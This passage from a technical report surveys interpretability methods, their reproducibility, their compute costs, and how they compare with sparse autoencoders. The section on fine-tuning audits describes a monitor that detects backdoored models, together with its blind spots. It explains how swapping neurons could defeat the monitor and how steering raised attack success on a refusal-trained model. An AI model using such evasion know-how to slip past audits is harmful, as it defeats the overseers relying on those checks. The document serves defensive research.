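The 32-bit format gives 258 both times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this matters on GPUs because they split a calculation across many parallel threads and may combine the partial results in different orders.

The effects can be large when a model generates text, since one changed token affects every token after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a test of models in BF16 without random sampling. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

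An SVD doesn't compound errors in this way, but it is sensitive to near-ties. Near 3, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, so rounding an intermediate sum can introduce an error of up to 0.008. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 3 and 2.99, an off-diagonal error of that size would turn the eigenvectors by 29 degrees. Methods that use only the weights can easily avoid this problem, because BF16 weights convert exactly to 64-bit numbers and the auditor can run the whole SVD in that format. Activations are harder because the network itself computes them, usually at low precision.

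Methods with a hard cutoff can also amplify tiny differences. If an activation's error is just below ITDA's threshold on one machine and just above it on another, only the second machine adds a dictionary entry, and every later decision could then differ.

### What exact agreement takes

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone could replay a training step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. They work at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for this. They reserve "determinism" for getting the same result on the same machine, and call agreement across different machines "bitwise reproducibility". To achieve the latter, they had to control several things:

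- Every sum runs in one fixed order on all hardware.
- Some processors compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two, so the software always uses two.
- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so every other processor has to do the same.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, not on how a GPU divides the work.
- The order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

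Donaghy and colleagues publish the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. An auditor replays a step on a single machine and compares its hash with the published one. The run had 80,957 steps, so they propose dividing the work among many auditors. Checking many steps matters because a few training examples can be enough to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates. If only one step had been tampered with, an auditor who checked 100 random steps would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

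All this made training on 48 GPUs about five times slower than with ordinary optimised code. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and its average score on a ten-task benchmark suite was 50.1, compared with 61.5. A full audit would prove that the model came from the declared data and recipe, but not that it is safe, because a harmful document in the published dataset would pass every check.

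The same techniques could make SAE training reproducible bit for bit. An SAE trained this way would fully satisfy the second and third premises, but a different seed would still give a different dictionary. For most decompositions, matching results to within a sensible tolerance is probably enough.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

The best applied case for weight decomposition in auditing concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Many people release fine-tuned versions of open models without the data they used. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and take the SVD of the difference:

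$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^T$$

They do this for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keep the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each. While the model runs, their monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. It stores the lowest and highest values so far, flags any input with a value outside this range, and then widens the range to include that value.

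False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more inputs. With $t$ directions there are $2t$ extremes, and the latest of $n$ similar inputs has roughly a $1/n$ chance of setting any particular extreme. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 256,000 inputs, although the measured rates were much lower than this bound.

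Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. They ran it first on ordinary conversations, then on prompts with the trigger. Some models were trained with LoRA, which adds a small low-rank update to the weights, and others with full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. "Multi-trigger" here refers to the backdoor type labeled mtba in the paper.

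| Models | Flagged by the end of the response | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four other trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, multi-trigger | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two other trigger types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, multi-trigger | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with different words. The LoRA tests are also a favourable case because a low-rank change has few singular directions, so the results for full fine-tuning are more impressive.

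In a case study of one poisoned model, PCA on activations did much worse than the SVD. PCA separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. The SVD finds its directions without any triggered prompts, which is a real advantage because an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor might not have any.

The monitor still can't flag anything until the trigger appears in use. Its results also depend on the order of the inputs, because a trigger that appears early widens the range, and the monitor may then miss later uses. It was less reliable on models trained to forget a topic, flagging between 36% and 95% of responses about that topic.

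Some causal evidence also supports the directions. One of these models was trained to refuse harmful requests. Changing its activations along the directions, together with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%.

A malicious developer could probably defeat the method by rewriting the weights. Take the matrix from the earlier hand calculation as the output matrix of an MLP, and suppose the developer does no fine-tuning at all but swaps the two hidden neurons. The network's behaviour stays the same, yet the difference is

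$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 5 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its only output direction is proportional to $(-3, 1)$, which is unrelated to any new behaviour. Matching each neuron to its counterpart in the original model would undo a simple swap, but undoing the rewritings possible inside attention heads would take more work.

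### Fine-tuning has seeds too

An SVD of the weight difference describes one fine-tuned model. What an auditor learns from it may not hold for that type of fine-tuning in general, because fine-tuning results vary with the random seed and a deterministic analysis can't remove that variation.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026), Chen, Le and colleagues ran 500 prompts through Qwen3-1.7B and used fixed SAEs to record which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22. The 10,000 strongest pairs form a graph. The distance between two graphs is one minus the fraction of pairs in either graph that appear in both.

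The table compares three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers, DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column gives the number of runs that were further from the original model than any two runs were from each other.

| Training | Distance from original model | Distance between runs | Runs outside the range |
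|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changes the graph in a way that recurs. For GRPO, someone who compared one trained model with the original would see a change of about 0.036 and might credit it to reinforcement learning, although two GRPO runs differ from each other by just as much. (This doesn't prove that GRPO has no consistent effect, because all the runs could share a change that the comparison can't isolate.)

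Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what such comparisons can establish. If the original model were just like another run, four runs would make five models in total, and the original would be the odd one out at most one time in five. This argument therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the difference is. They later trained 20 SFT runs, which lowered the limit to 1/21. All 20 fell outside the range.

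Their study also shows that hardware can affect the graphs substantially. Graphs built on the same GPU architecture matched bit for bit, but rebuilding one on a different architecture changed it about as much as changing the training seed did. In the original results, the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training went from 12 to 29 to 60 steps, which suggested an effect that grew with training. When they rebuilt the graphs on one architecture, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew that interpretation. They had hashes of the data and scripts for some runs, but they couldn't rebuild one GRPO graph because the checkpoint no longer existed.

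### Repeatable is not the same as correct

A method that always returned the first ten coordinate axes would pass any test of repeatability, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against specific alternative explanations.

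In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in others they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. They also used Pythia's weights from before training. They then had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, and measured how well the explanations predicted where the latents fired.

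In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly. A control that gave each token a new random vector at each appearance scored close to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from them.

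Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the SAE instead. Their main baseline starts with random decoder directions and keeps each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at or above 0.8 during training. Across several types of SAE, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, where fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

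This baseline is only partly random, though. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder, one SAE type had an editing score of 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 after full training. However, in a test that uses the single best latent to recognise a concept, frozen random directions could match the trained SAE at 0.70. With 73,728 latents to choose from, a few will probably match any concept by chance.

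### Controls for methods without training

Training-free methods need the same controls, and ICA may need them most. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks look interpretable because text already has sparse structure, which the network preserves. Multiplying the token vectors by a random invertible matrix doesn't change the sources that ICA recovers, so ICA could find readable components in an untrained network. Real layers aren't linear, but Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of small random MLPs also looked sparse. Exemplar partitioning has a similar weakness, since a random network can still put occurrences of the same word close together.

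So a study of ICA components should run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network, and mix random directions from the trained network with the components it gives labellers, without telling them which are which. Millidge and Black applied the first control to weights, using random matrices. Chen and colleagues ran the second by replacing their SAE with random directions, and the effect of SFT stood out just as clearly. Their result therefore depends on the dictionary only for the names of the features that changed.

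Deterministic methods that use data need to be rerun on different samples for the same reason that SAEs need to be trained with several seeds. PCA on a fixed set of a million tokens gives the same components every time, even if another million tokens would give different ones. A researcher can split the text in half, fit each half, match the directions and report how similar they are. For weight-only methods, the equivalent is to perturb the weights slightly, for example by rounding them, and see which directions change.

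Causal tests are also needed, with a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues removed the features that had lost their connections to one heavily connected feature during SFT. This changed that feature's activity up to several times more than removing the same number of random features did. Chen and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because the random features weren't matched for strength. The effect was also no weaker after SFT than before, so the lost connections in the graph didn't correspond to a weaker causal link in the network.

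## What do trained dictionaries capture that these methods miss?

A deterministic method can still miss concepts because it has too few directions to represent them. SVD, PCA and standard ICA return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and SVD and PCA also force those directions to be perpendicular. If a network uses superposition, these methods can't give every concept its own direction.

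### Three concepts in a plane

The smallest case has three concepts in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose exactly one concept is active at a time, always with strength 1, and all three are equally common. The activations are then just these three points. Their mean is zero, and their covariance is

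$$C = \tfrac13\left(d_1d_1^T + d_2d_2^T + d_3d_3^T\right) = \tfrac12 I$$

The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes. If a program happened to return the coordinate axes, the first would match concept 1, but the second would have concept 2 at one end and concept 3 at the other.

Kurtosis-based ICA has no preferred axes either, because the excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction. Another measure of non-Gaussianity might favour some axes, but ICA would still return only two, and they would be perpendicular because whitening rescales these data equally in every direction. No two of the concepts are perpendicular, so at most one axis could match a concept.

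A sparse, non-negative dictionary with three entries fits the data exactly, using one entry with strength 1 for each activation. An SAE can do this with encoder vectors equal to the $d_i$ and no bias. When concept 1 is active, the encoder computes $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Without sparsity, the strengths would not be unique, because the three directions add up to zero and adding the same amount to all three strengths wouldn't change the reconstruction.

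### When sparse recovery fails

If all three concepts are active with equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as when none are active, so no method could recover the concepts from it. With only concepts 1 and 2 active, just one non-negative code still uses at most two entries, but the simple SAE does not find it. Its readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so it rebuilds the activation at half its size. Sparse recovery therefore needs concepts that are rarely active together.

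It also fails if there are too many concepts for the dimension. If we add three more concepts along the opposite directions, concepts 1 and 2 together give exactly the same vector as the new concept opposite concept 3, since $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$. A sparse dictionary will use the single entry, even when concepts 1 and 2 were the real cause.

Correlated concepts cause problems when the dictionary is too small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. In one case, feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur on 10%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1.

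It doesn't, and a short calculation shows why. Leave out the bias terms, and let one unit vector $l$ serve as both encoder and decoder. The squared error is smallest when the average of $(l\cdot x)^2$ is largest, so the best $l$ is the top eigenvector of

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^T] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is proportional to $(1, 0.30)$. Mixing in some of feature 2 lowers the average error from 0.10 to 0.07. This is the same calculation as PCA without centring, so an SAE with too few latents can have the same defect as PCA. Chanin and colleagues call it hedging. With one latent per feature, their SAEs recovered features that were correlated but could each occur alone.

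One test for hedging in Gemma-2-2B added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents contained pieces of missing features, those pieces should move into the new latents. At every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents' directions changed more along the new latents' directions than along random ones, though the effect was much smaller in large SAEs. Comparing against random directions may exaggerate the effect, because both the changes to an SAE and its new latents probably lie mostly in the directions where activations vary most.

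### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary reduces hedging, but the extra latents don't necessarily represent new concepts. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. They don't think this is necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to identify and the finer distinction may be useful.

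Absorption is more serious. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". An accurate dictionary reconstructs this activation exactly using two latents with strength 1 each, so the usual sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths, is 2. A single latent along the sum of the two vectors, scaled to length one, also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Since "short" always starts with S, training favours a "short" latent that includes "starts with S", and a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short".

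Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the SAE absorbed feature 0 into the latent for feature 1 but still recovered features 2 and 3. The setup had no superposition and a latent for every feature, so the sparsity penalty caused the absorption.

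They also found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's similarity to the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, deleting that latent no longer had much effect on how the model spelled the word.

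Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. An auditor who used a latent to find every example of a concept could miss some for no apparent reason. Choosing a smaller SAE isn't a good solution, because smaller SAEs hedge more. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* shows that they also hedge more, because their inner levels act as very small SAEs.

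Extra capacity produces artefacts, but a smaller basis isn't necessarily correct. In the four-feature experiment, PCA would do worse than the SAE. Feature 0 is active 25% of the time and the others 5%, so the top principal component would tilt about 14 degrees from feature 0 towards feature 1. PCA couldn't separate features 2 and 3 because their variances are equal. It has no sparsity penalty to cause absorption, but it still mixes related concepts.

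### Overcomplete dictionaries without gradients

The limit on the number of directions doesn't apply to every training-free method. Exemplar partitioning would store all three directions from the plane if its distance setting were below $\sqrt3$, the distance between each pair. For ITDA, the result depends on how many entries it can use per activation. Suppose it has already stored $d_1$ and $d_2$. With two entries, orthogonal matching pursuit rebuilds $d_3$ exactly, because ITDA allows negative strengths and $d_3 = -d_1 - d_2$, so ITDA never stores $d_3$. With one entry, the squared error is 0.75, so ITDA stores $d_3$ if its threshold is below 0.75.

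These dictionaries succeed here only because each concept sometimes occurs alone. If every activation combines a colour with a shape, as in the earlier blue-square example, a greedy dictionary can store only the combinations. Gradient descent can move an entry to a point that matches no activation, so a trained dictionary can learn a separate entry for "blue".

Clustering also has a built-in form of absorption. If "short" belongs to only one region, it can't also belong to a separate region for words that start with S. A finer setting divides broad regions into narrow ones, so feature splitting can also occur without gradient descent.

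### Regions with their own directions

Some structure doesn't fit a single list of directions, however long. A distinction may matter only for certain activations, or a concept may need several dimensions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore use mixtures of factor analysers, which combine clustering with separate directions for each cluster. An activation in region $k$ has the form

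$$x = \mu_k + W_kz + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are directions of variation within it, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The researchers used up to 32,000 regions with ten directions each. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers the word "National". Its centre promotes words like "Museum" and "Association", while one of its directions promotes sports and another promotes committees and Congress.

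This method requires training. A clustering algorithm supplies the initial centres, but the directions start at random, and gradient descent then adjusts both. The rotation problem also occurs within each region, so the fit can identify the subspace but not individual directions, such as the one for sports.

The table shows accuracy on a benchmark that tests whether changing the part a method selects changes the model's answer in the right way. The first three variables are facts about an entity, and "answer position" is where the right answer appears in a multiple-choice question. All four methods use labelled examples to select the relevant part, and DAS also uses them to learn its directions.

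| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
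| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE in every row, perhaps partly because Shafran and colleagues fitted it to the benchmark's own training data, whereas the SAEs probably came from general text. PCA beat the SAE in four of the eight rows, by 9 to 13 points for answer position, and beat the mixture in one. Having more directions is therefore not enough to make a method better at finding what the model uses.

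Shafran and colleagues also repeated the Gemma tests using only the centres of the regions. The scores for the three facts barely changed, but accuracy for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. A dictionary of cluster centres may therefore be adequate for facts about an entity, though gradient descent had adjusted the centres used here. Such a dictionary misses variables that the network represents as variation within a region.

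### Training against the model's output

The limit on directions applies to weights too. With the three directions from earlier,

$$I = \tfrac23\left(d_1d_1^T + d_2d_2^T + d_3d_3^T\right)$$

so a matrix that simply copies a plane could consist of two rules or three. The SVD always returns two. The matrix itself can't settle the question, but the way the rest of the network uses it might.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the model's output to choose the pieces. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

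$$W = \sum_c u_cv_c^T + \Delta$$

There can be more pieces than the SVD would return. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small. A second network assigns each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every token. VPD then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, runs the model with the changed weights, and penalises any change in its predictions. It chooses some of these numbers at random and others adversarially, to change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that are important too often.

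The model must therefore tolerate the removal of unimportant pieces in any combination. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does change the result, so both have to count as important. This rule also prevents VPD from creating a separate piece for every training input and marking all the others as unimportant, because the others would interfere whenever they were switched back on.

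Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose 24 weight matrices together in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition has about 10,000 pieces and uses an average of 205 on each token. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different sets of pieces present and $\Delta$ left out. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

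| Weights used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The important pieces alone preserve much of the model's behaviour, but not all. Compute recovered is a harsh measure because most of the improvement in loss comes early in training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 10% of compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although the two models may not be comparable.

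The decomposition is much weaker against an adversarial search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, measured from the original predictions to the guesses. Some supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential in combination.

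Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness could be too strict. For example, removing only the second piece of the three-piece matrix changes the output for $d_1$ from $d_1$ to $d_1 + \tfrac13d_2$. That error might not affect a later layer, but an adversary with thousands of pieces can combine many small errors that point the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. For now, it would be risky to treat a low importance score as proof that a piece can be ignored.

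VPD can also find computations that span several attention heads, which an SVD of each head would divide. In the model's second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention.

Training on the model's output can create its own artefacts, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with transcoders, sparse networks that replace MLPs. Some of these transcoders were trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations. They raised the loss by as little as 0.18 in that setting, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received the output of the replacements before it. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings, so it was less accurate than the best transcoders under their own training conditions but far more consistent.

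VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use (active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. They also report that only 2.7% of pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for one kind of transcoder. This second result is weaker evidence, because VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run.

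Between training runs with different seeds, the average similarity between a piece and its best match was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with about 0.13 for the random starting vectors. Transcoders, each trained to reproduce the output of a single MLP, reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case VPD's pieces wouldn't be canonical even if its training worked perfectly.

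## How do the costs grow with model size?

Trained dictionaries can represent more than an SVD or PCA, but they take far more resources to produce. A decomposition can require computation, storage or human time at five stages: collecting activations, fitting, storing the parts, labelling them, and using them to describe new inputs. Training-free methods save mostly on fitting and the data it needs, so the overall saving depends on how much the other stages require.

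### Factoring the weights

An SVD of an $m \times n$ matrix, where $m$ is the smaller side, takes about

$$c\,m^2n$$

operations. An operation here is one multiplication plus one addition, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. The hand calculation at the start of this report shows where $m^2n$ comes from. It began by multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. On the smaller side that product has $m^2$ entries, and each is a sum of $n$ terms. Finding its eigenvectors then takes some multiple of $m^3$ operations, and $m^3$ is never larger than $m^2n$.

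The output matrix of each MLP in Gemma-2-2B is 2,304 by 9,216, so $m^2n$ is about $4.9 \times 10^{10}$. In Llama 3.1 405B, the same matrix is 16,384 by 53,248, so $m^2n$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$, or about 290 times as large. The larger matrix has only 41 times as many entries, so it needs about seven times as much computation per entry.

This is still cheap. Running a model on one token takes roughly one operation per parameter. If $c$ is 10, factoring the larger matrix costs about as much as running Llama 3.1 405B on 350 tokens. The model has 126 layers with three matrices of this size in each, and factoring all of them costs about as much as running it on 130,000 tokens. (An SVD uses a GPU less efficiently than a model does, so it would take longer than this suggests.)

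Attention heads are cheaper again. A head's value-output product in this model is 16,384 by 16,384, but the head passes everything through only 128 dimensions. One can therefore write $W_O = Q_1R_1$ and $W_V^T = Q_2R_2$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors and each $R$ is 128 by 128. Then

$$W_OW_V = Q_1\,(R_1R_2^T)\,Q_2^T$$

and only the small matrix in the middle needs an SVD. Multiplying its singular vectors by $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives those of the full product. The cost is a multiple of $16{,}384 \times 128^2$, about 16,000 times less than $m^2n$ for the full product.

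### Collecting and fitting activations

PCA on $N$ activations with $d$ dimensions needs $Nd^2$ operations for the covariance matrix. For a million activations, this is $5.3 \times 10^{12}$ operations in Gemma-2-2B and $2.7 \times 10^{14}$ in Llama 3.1 405B. Collecting the activations takes about $NP$ operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters, so the covariance matrix adds a fraction $d^2/P$ to the computation, or 0.2% for the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger one. A single run supplies activations for every layer, and computing a covariance matrix for each of the larger model's 126 layers adds about 8% in total.

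ICA requires more computation because every FastICA iteration goes through the data twice, using $2Nd^2$ operations in total. With a million activations per layer, Liu and Han needed 2,741 iterations across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, or about $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations. This is 26 times the computation needed to run GPT-2 Small on a million tokens.

A million activations may also be too few for a wider model. That is about 1,300 per dimension in GPT-2 Small but only 61 in Llama 3.1 405B. Matching GPT-2 Small's ratio in Llama 3.1 405B would take 21 million activations, and each iteration would then require nearly 10,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 Small.

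The table gives rough operation counts. $M$ is the number of dictionary entries and $k$ is the number that ITDA uses per activation.

| Method | Collecting | Fitting | Numbers to store | Describing one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of one matrix | None | $c\,m^2n$ | $m^2 + mn$ | At most $mn$ |
| PCA | $NP$ | $Nd^2 + c\,d^3$ | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| ICA | $NP$ | $2Nd^2$ per iteration | $2d^2$ | $d^2$ |
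| Exemplar partitioning | $NP$ | Up to $NMd$ | $Md$ | $Md$ |
| ITDA | $NP$ | Up to $kNMd$ | $Md$ | $kMd$ |
| SAE | $NP$ | $6NMd$ | $2Md$ | $Md$ |

An SAE's encoder and decoder have $Md$ weights each, and training them takes about three times as much computation as running them. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations takes $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and running the model to get those activations takes about 11 times as many. With a million latents and 16 billion tokens, training the SAE takes over five times as much computation as running the model. Leask and colleagues note that the largest public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have almost 5 billion parameters, about twice as many as the model itself.

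### What whole suites of SAEs cost

Researchers often want an SAE for every layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. A Google DeepMind blog post (2024) gives the total as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which is consistent with the GPT-3 figure.

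The project also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so 8 billion activations from one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original, and training more than 1 trillion parameters.

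Dictionaries that span several layers grow even faster. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the decoder connects every pair of layers, so both the number of parameters and the computation in its simplest form grow with the square of the number of layers. Software that skips inactive latents makes the computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but doesn't reduce the number of parameters. The Gemma Scope 2 release includes transcoders that span all layers only for the two smallest models.

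The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, each SAE has about 840 million parameters. That model has 64 layers, each with SAEs at two sparsity levels, so the full set of 128 SAEs has about 107 billion parameters, four times as many as the model itself. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 14 GPUs to cover every layer of two smaller Qwen models, but covered only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

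A single SAE can take much less compute to train. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that a run of about 100 million tokens on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 7.91 hours on one GPU. At that speed, 4 billion tokens would take 13 days. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used 150 million tokens for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each SAE takes up about half a gigabyte. How much a training-free method saves therefore depends heavily on the SAE it is compared with.

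### ITDA on very large models

Leask and colleagues say that building an ITDA dictionary takes 1% of the time of training an SAE. In their main comparison, ITDA reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs were trained on hundreds of millions. Their timings for GPT-2 Small show a smaller saving, with ITDA taking 8 minutes and SAEs taking 2 to 8 hours, so ITDA took 1.7% to 6.7% of the time. But on Gemma 2 2B, ITDA's reconstructions were substantially worse than those of SAEs.

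The method was fast enough to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU, from a million activations. The GPU can only have fitted the dictionaries, because at 16 bits per weight the 70B model alone needs 140 gigabytes, far more than a consumer GPU holds. The activations came through NNsight and NDIF, tools that give researchers remote access to large models.

Leask and colleagues also considered it infeasible to run benchmarks such as SAEBench on these models, because of the resources needed to collect activations rather than to run ITDA. Their case study instead describes three latents, which they say they cherry-picked, from a dictionary of 17,939 for one layer of the 70B model. This shows that ITDA can find some readable latents in a large model, but not how common they are.

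Using the dictionary is also slower. Each step of matching pursuit compares the remainder with every entry, so $k$ steps take about $k$ times as much computation as one pass through an SAE encoder of the same size. Storing the dot products between all pairs of entries avoids most of this work. That is easy for 17,939 entries, but a million entries would need a table of $10^{12}$ numbers. Trained dictionaries without an encoder have a similar problem. In Choi and colleagues' method, computing the strengths takes about 69% of each training step.

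### A new calculation for every prompt

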